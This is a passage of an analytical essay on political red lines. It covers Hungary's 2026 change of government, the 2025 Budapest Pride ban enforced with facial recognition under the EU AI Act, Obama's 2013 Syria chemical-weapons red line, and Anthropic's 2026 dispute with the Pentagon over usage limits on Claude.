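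But Tisza's victory depended on circumstances that another country might lack. Magyar had spent twenty years in Fidesz and knew how it won. Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) explains that the electoral system favoured rural votes and gave a large bonus to any party that won enough of them. Earlier challengers rarely campaigned outside the big cities, but Magyar sometimes held rallies in six or eight villages a day. Once Tisza had won enough rural votes, it received the bonus Orbán had designed for himself. Sadurski's *Special Feature* (2026) notes that the result almost exactly mirrored 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 per cent of the vote into about 68 per cent of the seats.

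The rallies also helped to reveal hidden opposition. State-aligned media gave Magyar almost no favourable coverage, so his supporters could not learn from television how numerous they were. They learned it by seeing their neighbours at rallies in village squares. Scheppele writes that the crowds grew as people saw how many others were ready for change.

A pardon scandal opened the way, rather than any of the legal steps. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that their president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned within days, a huge crowd protested in Budapest, and Magyar became famous by publicly breaking with the government. People could see what was wrong with the pardon without any legal knowledge. This fits the American finding that misconduct unites people more readily than constitutional change does, although Hispán also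 stresses high inflation, a stagnant economy and poor public services.

Magyar had some protection from outside Hungary, because the European Parliament refused to lift his immunity as a member when Hungarian prosecutors pursued him over a minor offence. Most important, Orbán's government let people vote and then counted the votes. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) says that there was "no level playing field", but observers rated the voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited and rated virtually all the counts positively. Orbán accepted defeat, but nobody knows what he would have done after a narrow loss, or how Hungarians would have responded if he had refused to leave office.

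The election worked as Fearon's theory predicts. It gave people with different grievances from the past sixteen years a single day to act together, at almost no risk. A government that erodes democracy gradually can keep holding elections for a long time. It can also move on to manipulating the vote count in small steps, and people may again struggle to agree on what has happened.

### Undoing the changes by the same means

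If Tisza had won only an ordinary majority, the cardinal laws and most of Fidesz's appointees would have stayed. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that even with two thirds of the seats, the new government faces entrenched officials, a hollowed-out state and an empty treasury. The government took office on 12 May. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which rules out Orbán's return. In July it passed the 17th amendment to the constitution, which ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen and who had refused to resign. The amendment also reduced the number of cardinal laws, restored the Constitutional Court's power over budget and tax laws, and set an age limit of 70 that removed four of the court's 15 judges.

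The public had five days to comment on the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that the government had a mandate to repair the rule of law, but objects that it bypassed the existing impeachment procedure. The report also compares the age limit with the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011. McCarthy's *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (2026) argues from the right that the mandate does not extend to weakening barriers that had helped defend Hungary's sovereignty against Brussels. Most Hungarians did not seem troubled; 68 per cent supported the governing party in a July poll that OSW cites.

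This is the Democrat's Dilemma on a national scale. Leaving Fidesz's appointees in place would have let a defeated party obstruct its successor for years, but removing them by constitutional amendment may look to Fidesz voters like what their opponents had complained about since 2010. The case also shows why a tripwire against slow erosion is hard to write. A rule such as "resist if a majority changes the constitution to remove the heads of independent bodies" would have fired in 2011, when Orbán's majority cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka. The same rule would have fired in 2026 against the government that later nominated Baka to replace Sulyok. People who think the first removal was an abuse and the second a repair need a rule that distinguishes them and that their opponents would also accept.

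A procedural tripwire might work better, for example that no party may rewrite the constitution or the electoral law alone. The government plans to replace the whole constitution, and in early December 2026 it published a bill on how to prepare the new one. According to *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), a 40-member body would include the opposition, universities and civic groups but have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text. Tisza has enough seats to pass that text without opposition votes, as Fidesz did with its own constitution in 2011.

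## Budapest 2025: facial recognition used against a banned march

One of Fidesz's last steps before it lost power did draw a large crowd. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to ban Pride, the annual march for LGBTQ rights, and to use facial recognition to identify and fine anyone who went anyway. On 28 June more people marched in Budapest than at any previous Pride there. Nine days later the police said they would take no action against the marchers.

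### The ban and the march

Orbán announced the plan in February 2025, when he told Pride's organisers not to bother preparing that year's march. Parliament passed the law within a day, by 136 votes to 27. D&T's *Hungary's Parliament Passes Law to Ban Pride Events* (2025) quotes his reason: "We won't let woke ideology endanger our kids". A 2021 law already restricted what people under 18 could see of homosexuality and gender change. The new law banned any assembly that "depicts or promotes" them. A constitutional amendment then put children's right to protection and moral development above every other right except the right to life.

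Marchers risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), which Reclaiming's *Hungary's Pride Ban* puts at around 40 per cent of the median salary. Organisers risked a year in prison. Marchers could not refuse to pay and go to jail instead, as protesters sometimes do, because under the law the state would collect unpaid fines like a tax. They also could not legally hide their faces from the cameras, because covering one's face at any assembly was already a crime.

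Budapest's liberal mayor, Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would hold the march as a municipal event. The police banned it anyway, and the city did not challenge the ban in court. The justice minister threatened the organisers with prison and the marchers with fines. The organisers put the crowd at more than 200,000 (Silk, 2025, *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants*).

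The police said they would not initiate proceedings against the marchers because the city's role and its contradictory statements might have led many people to think the march was legal (Telex, *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants*, 2025). The city's manoeuvre thus gave marchers an excuse and let the police back down without admitting that they could not fine everyone.

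However, prosecutors charged Karácsony on 28 January 2026 for organising the march. They also charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had led a Pride march in the southern city of Pécs despite a ban that Hungary's supreme court upheld. Courts suspended both cases in March. In April, days after Orbán's defeat, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law. Prosecutors concluded that organising a march was no crime if the ban on it rested on an unlawful provision, and they dropped the charge against Karácsony on 4 June (Benics, 2026, *Vége a Budapest Pride-ügynek, ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben*). They also dropped the charge against Buzás-Hábel (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Freedom prevails*).

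The police accepted the 2026 march in Budapest, but nine days before it, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) noted that rules the police could use against marchers were still in force. Ellerton's *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* (2026) reports that on 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the passages on homosexuality and transgender identity from the child-protection law. The power to use facial recognition for petty offences is in a separate act, so removing those passages does not end it.

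### From a photograph to a fine

Hungary has allowed facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and since 2024 for petty offences that carry a jail term. The 2025 law extended it to every petty offence, including jaywalking. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, describes how the search works. The next table combines that analysis with an account that Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee sent to a United Nations expert in November 2025.

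| Step | Can a marcher see it? |
|---|---|
| Police film the crowd with hand-held cameras, vehicles, drones and street cameras | Mostly |
| Police open petty-offence proceedings, on the spot or later | Not always |
| Police send a still image to the forensic institute's system, which turns the face into a biometric template (a numerical description) | No |
| The system compares the template with its register and returns codes for the five closest matches | No |
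| An officer uses the codes to call up official photographs and decides which, if any, shows the suspect | No |
| A fine arrives by post | Yes |

The register holds templates made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, so it covers nearly every Hungarian adult. In the older procedure, which criminal investigators use, two experts must independently agree on a match. The automatic version for petty offences returns the five closest faces rather than a yes or no, and leaves the choice to the police. If they searched for a French visitor who is not in the register, it would presumably return five Hungarians who look similar, and an officer would have to reject them all.

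The authorities refused to tell the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union which software they used, how accurate and fast it was, or how many faces it could process. Police bodies said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications.

There is no public evidence that the police ran any marcher's face through the system. The law allows the police to run a search only after opening proceedings, and they said they would open none against participants. If they obeyed the law, they did not search for anyone merely for attending. But they could have used facial recognition in the criminal investigation of the organisers, and nobody outside the authorities can check whether they made other searches. Hungarians who defied the system in June were therefore responding to a published threat, and if they had waited for proof that the police were using it, they might still not have it.

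### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, a law regulating artificial intelligence, has prohibited some uses outright since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(h), police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking;
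- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, national law has to permit the use, and a judge or another independent authority normally has to approve it first. Attending a banned march carried only a fine, so none of the exceptions applied.

The AI Act does not prohibit identifying people later from recordings. It classes this as high-risk and attaches conditions, which were not yet in force in June 2025. Whether the Hungarian law breached the Act's ban on real-time identification therefore depended largely on how quickly identification followed recording. The Act counts identification as real-time if it happens "without a significant delay". Short delays still count as real-time, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a moment. Under the European Commission's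 guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

EDRi argues that the Hungarian system could meet this definition. Officers can open proceedings during a march, send in a still from their own footage over a direct connection, and receive five possible matches while the person is still on the route. The law does not require them to wait until the march is over. However, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Q&A* (2025), written with two other groups to advise marchers, said that identification "does not happen in real time", because the system analyses still photographs afterwards. By November the Committee had joined the UN submission that calls the system effectively near-real-time. The *Q&A* addressed what the police would probably do, while the submission addressed what the law let them do.

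A Commission spokesperson took a third position, telling Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether the police used the software live or after the event. In Context's *Will Hungary use facial recognition at Pride and is it legal?* (2025), a spokesperson added that using it on Pride marchers would violate the EU's data-protection rules in either case.

Lawyers could also dispute whether the prohibition covers petty offences, since it refers to "criminal offences". EDRi replies that European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and that Hungary's data law treats petty-offence cases as law enforcement. It adds that organising a banned march is a crime even under Hungary's definition, and that cameras used to find organisers also capture everyone else. I find no weakness in that last point, but only a court could settle the question.

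 The ruling of April 2026 concerned the 2021 child-protection law and left this question open.

A limit that depends on how soon police search for a face makes a poor tripwire, because someone in the crowd can see a camera but cannot tell whether the search will happen in two minutes or two weeks. Schelling's "no gas" works because nobody has to time anything to apply it. "No facial recognition at protests" would be about as simple, but the EU did not adopt that rule.

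### Safety in numbers

The law specified facial recognition, a technology that anyone with an identity card could imagine being used on them. It also gave opponents a date, a place and a clear way to refuse, because attending the march was itself the offence. Thousands had protested in March when parliament passed the law, but the June march gave everyone a shared date and three months to prepare. The government had again singled out one minority, but this time it threatened anyone who marched in support with the same fine.

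The Hungarian Helsinki Committee told people that the more of them came, the less risky it would be for each. Suppose the police can complete 5,000 cases and fine each person the full 200,000 forints. If they pick people at random from a crowd of N, the average cost of attending is

200,000 × 5,000/N forints.

The expected fine per person is 100,000 forints in a crowd of 10,000, and 5,000 forints, or about €12, in a crowd of 200,000. Someone willing to risk 20,000 forints would go only if they expected at least 50,000 people. This is the same coordination game as in the strike example, except that a larger crowd makes each person less likely to be punished, whether or not the protest achieves anything.

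The figure of 5,000 is invented, but there was a real limit on how many fines the police could process. To fine someone for attending, they had to show that the person had heard a warning and stayed. Anyone they fined by post could demand a hearing and then go to court, and the rights groups promised template appeals and recruited lawyers. The police had two years before the offence lapsed. At one hour of official work per case, 200,000 cases would have taken more than a hundred person-years. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how the police would cope with thousands of cases at once, they replied only that related cases "may be merged".

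The size of the crowd protected the marchers but not Karácsony or Buzás-Hábel. The authorities could identify both men without facial recognition, and a bigger crowd did not make them harder to prosecute. A movement that relies on safety in numbers still needs a few people who will risk prosecution without that protection.

### Other reasons for the turnout

Many people may have come mainly to oppose Orbán, with an election less than a year away, and this probably explains much of the turnout. Party organisation explains less of it. Ellerton writes that Magyar, Tisza's leader, avoided LGBTQ rights during his campaign. The march could still show Tisza's voters how many others were fed up with the government, even though the party did not lead it.

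Foreign visitors added to the crowd and made it politically harder to break up. Politekon's blog post *Hungary's Face Recognition Will Be Used Against Pride Marchers* (2025) cites a CNN report that at least 70 members of the European Parliament attended. Visitors from other EU countries had less to fear from the cameras because the register does not contain their faces. But there is no count of marchers by nationality, and visitors would have had to come in extraordinary numbers to account for a crowd that size.

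It is unclear whether people marched in defiance of facial recognition, because the same law also contained the ban and the fines. A ban on Pride without any new technology might have drawn just as many people. The march does show that the threat of being identified was not enough to keep the marchers at home once they expected a large crowd and had the city's support.

### Evidence that surveillance prevents protest

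The best evidence that such systems suppress protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local governments bought significantly more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

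Troubled places buy more facial recognition, so comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest and which officials cannot control. Where the authorities had already bought more of the technology, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than elsewhere. Other controls that arrived with the technology, such as extra police, may explain some of this effect. News reports also miss protests that the authorities break up early or keep out of the press. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than one march in one city.

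The two cases are compatible because the inputs to the formula differ. Much Chinese unrest is local, over matters such as wages or land, so the crowds are smaller. The Chinese police can also handle more cases, enough to deal with everyone in a small crowd, and the penalties can be far worse than a fine.

Surveillance deterred people in Hungary too. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee report that organisers cancelled some LGBTQ events, moved others under a municipality's protection and avoided content that might trigger a ban. This deterrence is easy to overlook because a cancelled discussion evening in a small town doesn't make the news the way a record crowd in the capital does.

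Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI systems that predict who is dangerous have a weakness that better engineering will not remove. Such a system needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. Lowering the threshold flags more innocent people, which provokes a backlash, while raising it misses more real opponents. Suppose a country of ten million has 1,000 people planning an uprising. A system that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, and might miss 300 of the plotters.

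Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors. Their example is China, which rigidly enforced its "zero covid" controls for years, then abruptly retreated from them in December 2022 after protests across the country. Economic strain also contributed to that retreat, so it is not a clean test. Their argument also applies better to secret plots than to marches. In Budapest the police did not have to predict who would break the law, because the marchers broke it openly.

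The work needed to fine each person after a facial recognition match protected the marchers, and AI could take over much of it. Ball (2026) observes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that mass surveillance used to produce more data than agencies could analyse, and argues that AI has removed this limit. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security), foresee systems that detect a minor offence and fine the offender immediately. If software that drafted notices and answered objections let the Hungarian police complete 50,000 cases instead of 5,000, a person willing to accept an expected fine of 20,000 forints would need to expect a crowd of 500,000.

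## Syria 2013: what a chemical-weapons red line did and did not achieve

The EU's rule on facial recognition depends on how soon police search for a face, which is a matter of degree. Schelling argued that limits in war hold best when they mark a difference in kind, such as gas or no gas. President Barack Obama drew such a line in August 2012, when he called chemical weapons a red line for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting an armed uprising. A year later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States did not strike, but Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

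### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Enemies can rarely negotiate the details of a limit while they are fighting, so each has to guess what the other will accept. For a puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people to play one of two commanders who had to divide a territory without talking, and whose troops would fight unless their lines matched. Twenty-eight people drew the line along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. A road might have made a fairer border, but the map had several roads and only one river.

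Schelling applied this reasoning to weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The armies of the Second World War could have allowed gas only in defence, or only after a warning, but neither side could know which rule the other had in mind. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, since a limit of ten is no more obvious than a limit of eleven.

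If leaders all expect the first nuclear explosion to bring rapid escalation, they will hesitate to cause it, even when a small nuclear bomb might do no more damage than a single raid with ordinary explosives. Each war fought without nuclear weapons strengthens that expectation. Schelling thought that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need. By the same reasoning, every use of gas that goes unanswered weakens the rule against it.

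Fear of retaliation in kind did much to keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use, but Schelling argued that the treaty only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to. Syrian civilians had no gas to retaliate with, so someone outside the war had to threaten retaliation for them.

### A line about "a whole bunch" of weapons

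Many people took a Syrian spokesman's remarks in July 2012 as the first confirmation that the country had chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association (2012), governments feared that the army might use the weapons or lose them to armed groups. Obama had both dangers in mind at a news conference on 20 August, when he said the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would "change my calculus" (The World, 2016).

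Obama's red line referred to "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons without saying how many that meant. Armies also move weapons to guard them better, so officials had to explain that they objected only to large movements that left the weapons open to capture, as reported in The World's *Obama administration draws bright red line, warns Syria against using, moving WMDs* (2013). Obama also warned of "enormous consequences" at the same news conference, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012), but did not say what they would be. Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) nevertheless called the remark a red line for military intervention, and most people came to understand it that way.

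Small chemical attacks soon followed the warning. On 19 March 2013 a chemical killed about 20 people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. Britain and France collected evidence of sarin there and elsewhere. In April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the government had used sarin on a small scale. In June, ten months after warning of enormous consequences, the White House expressed high confidence in that assessment and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died. It responded by promising the opposition more help, including military support.

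### Ghouta, and two votes

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets hit several opposition-held suburbs in the Ghouta area. The United States counted 1,429 dead, British intelligence at least 350, and France at least 281 from videos alone. A United Nations team under the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus to investigate the spring attacks. The government let the team into Ghouta five days after the attack there, after more shelling of the area. The inspectors interviewed survivors and doctors, took blood, urine and soil samples, and examined what remained of the rockets. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

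Others tried to establish who had carried out the Ghouta attack. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) recalls that the Syrian government denied involvement and blamed the rebels. The United States had blamed the government on 30 August, but relied partly on intercepted messages that the public could not examine. Human Rights Watch used the angles at which two rockets had landed to trace their paths back on a map, and found that the lines met at a Syrian army base more than nine kilometres away. Two American weapons specialists, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, then estimated that the larger rocket could fly only about two kilometres. Their estimate undermined the map evidence, but not the rest of the case against the government. In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's chemical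 weapons stockpile.

The politicians voted before the inspectors reported. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion by 285 votes to 272, although the motion promised another vote before any British strike. Members remembered that the 2003 intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong. Two days later Obama said he had decided to strike and had the authority to do so, but would ask Congress first. A Senate committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7. Neither the full Senate nor the House of Representatives voted, and Obama would probably have lost in the House.

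Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes threats that few doubt, such as a threat to defend one's own coast, from threats that a government has to make credible because it might prefer not to carry them out. Obama's threat was the second kind, since most Americans wanted to stay out of the war he was threatening to enter. He had also done little in advance to win over the members of Congress whose votes he then requested. On 4 September he said that he had not set the red line and that the world had, through the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Almost every country had joined that treaty, but it committed none of them to use force, so the threat was still his.

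### What Syria gave up

On 9 September a reporter asked the US secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to. Russia proposed such a handover the same day. Five days later the US and Russia agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that Obama had invoked. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September. The Council said it would impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but doing so would require a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

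The last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, during the war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Convention, confirmed that other countries had destroyed all of them and that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production plants. But OPCW inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration. They raised 26 issues from 2014 onwards and had resolved only 7 by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved possibly large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

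By April 2014 the Syrian air force was dropping chlorine. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon, but Syria could keep it for ordinary uses such as treating water. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war. They attributed about 98 per cent to the government and dated roughly 90 per cent after the Ghouta attack. Most involved chlorine, but sarin attacks resumed in 2017, and one killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun that April.

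Since Assad fell in December 2024, the new government has let inspectors look for the chemical weapons he hid. He had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. In May 2026 its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) adds that the teams found hexamine, an additive he considers a signature of the government's sarin. Both finds make it harder to believe that the rebels fired on Ghouta, though neither shows who did.

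In June Syria declared another production plant, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and some munitions. The American representative said the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction were empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. These munitions prove that Assad lied, but not that he kept a large stock of filled weapons. But inspectors did find a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could examine them.

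The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August it verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such operation in Syria since 2014. Inspectors identified more suspected equipment in early November, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). Syria has also destroyed a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

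### How long it took to name the attacker

After Ghouta, governments created bodies to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW team in 2015. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two mustard agent attacks. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to create their own investigation team. By January 2023 the two teams had blamed the government for nine attacks.

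| Attack | International body confirms use | International body names the attacker | American strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | After 26 days | No mandate to do so | None |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | After about 3 months | After nearly 7 months | After 3 days |
| Douma, April 2018 | After about 11 months | After nearly 5 years | After 7 days |

Both American strikes came long before any international finding. President Donald Trump relied on US intelligence agencies and did not ask Congress for approval. The later findings still mattered for sanctions, prosecutions and the historical record.

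The penalties that did depend on the certifier, the OPCW, were slow and light. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, and Syria did nothing. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks that had prompted the demand.

Years of work did not end the argument either. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the organization's account of the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma, and Russia emphasized their objections. The OPCW's investigation team later examined and rejected the alternative explanations. When inspectors found the hidden weapons in 2026, Russia's delegate still told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". A certifier can't expect to convince the violator's allies, but it does have to convince the people who would respond, many of whom in 2013 were members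 of the House of Commons.

### Would a strike have worked better?

Critics of Obama say that Assad crossed the line, faced no strike, and learned that he could keep using gas. The number of attacks after Ghouta supports this view, as do the hidden rockets, since Assad would presumably have declared more if he had feared punishment.

Obama's defenders answer that no air strike could have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Bombing the depots might have released some of the chemicals, and the rest would have stayed in a country where Islamic State was about to seize large areas. The next sarin attack that international investigators confirmed took place in March 2017, more than three years after the deal.

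The later strikes roughly indicate what force would have achieved in 2013. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that it said had launched the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later the Syrian government carried out a chemical attack on Douma. The United States, Britain and France then hit three sites with about a hundred missiles, and chemical attacks became rare, but by that time Assad was winning the war and needed them less. A single limited strike in 2013 would probably have paused the attacks and left the stockpile in place. The critics can reply that Obama could have threatened further strikes for each later attack, including those with chlorine. He did not, and this seems to me a more serious failure than calling off the 2013 strike.

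The red line had failed as a deterrent by the morning of 21 August, before Obama backed away from enforcing it. The threat of a strike afterwards did persuade Assad to give up most of his chemical weapons. For about two weeks, he and his Russian allies could not be sure that Congress would refuse to authorise a strike, and they preferred losing most of the weapons to taking that risk.

### Finding the gaps in a line

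In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman argues that rivals in a crisis look for ways to gain ground without crossing each other's red lines. Lines are easiest to get around when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. His main case is Berlin in 1948, where the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the Western sectors without attacking anyone. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, and the Soviets could have stopped the planes only by shooting first. In an earlier article, Altman counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state seized territory, compared with 13 when a state handed it over under threat.

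Obama did not specify how large a chemical attack would cross his red line, and small attacks were hard to verify. The disarmament deal was incomplete because it left Syria with its chlorine. To see why this matters, suppose that a response would do 10 units of harm to the attacker, and that under a vague line a response becomes more likely as the attack gets larger.

| Attack | Gain | Chance of response, vague line | Net result | Net result if any use has an 80% chance of response |
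|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2% | +0.8 | −7 |
| Medium | 3 | 10% | +2 | −5 |
| Large | 6 | 80% | −2 | −2 |

Under the vague red line, the attacker gains most from medium-sized attacks and can keep repeating them, much as a government using salami tactics keeps making small legal changes. If everyone expects a response to any use of chemical weapons, however small, no attack is worthwhile for the attacker.

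A series of unanswered attacks can also lower the attacker's estimate of the chance of a response to a large one. If that estimate falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the net result of a large attack rises from −2 to +3 and it becomes the best choice. Something like this may have happened between March and August 2013, but nobody outside Assad's circle knows. Commanders may also have killed more people at Ghouta than they intended.

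The Chemical Weapons Convention already drew Schelling's simple line of "no gas", since it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The governments that might have enforced it responded to sarin and large death tolls, but mostly not to chlorine. In practice they allowed some gas, and Syrian commanders could see which kinds and amounts brought no response.

### One president and a crowd

Obama had to persuade legislators, but once he had decided, he could have ordered the strike alone. He could also wait two weeks, accept a better offer and call the ships back. A population, by contrast, has to coordinate before it can threaten anything. If a ruler offers a partial concession, some people will want to accept it while others keep protesting.

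Delay also does more harm to a population resisting a power grab than it did to the governments responding to Syria. Those governments could still negotiate over the sarin stockpile when the UN reported 26 days after the attack, but a ruler who has controlled parliament and the television stations for that long may have arrested the people who would have led the resistance. In Seoul in 2024, lawmakers voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it was declared.

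## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two red lines

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work, and its rival OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic could not see what its customer did with Claude, so a breach of its red lines would be harder to detect than a breach of Obama's. The attacks by the foreign government Obama had warned left victims and rocket fragments for inspectors to examine.

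### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security risk and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

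In autumn 2025 Pentagon negotiators asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until five o'clock that Friday to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

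The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. More than an hour before the deadline on Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

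### Should a supplier set limits that the law does not?

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company deciding the matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations.

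Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government, arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the military.

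The government's argument matters here because the leaders of an AI company are among the people who might attempt a power grab. If they could decide which operations an army may carry out, they would have power that nobody elected them to hold. Anthropic's red lines gave it much less power than that, because they were terms in a contract and the company had no technical means of shutting down a model once the military had it.

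Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life. A promise to obey the law therefore protects people less than it seems to.

His main argument against using AI in fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence. He had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

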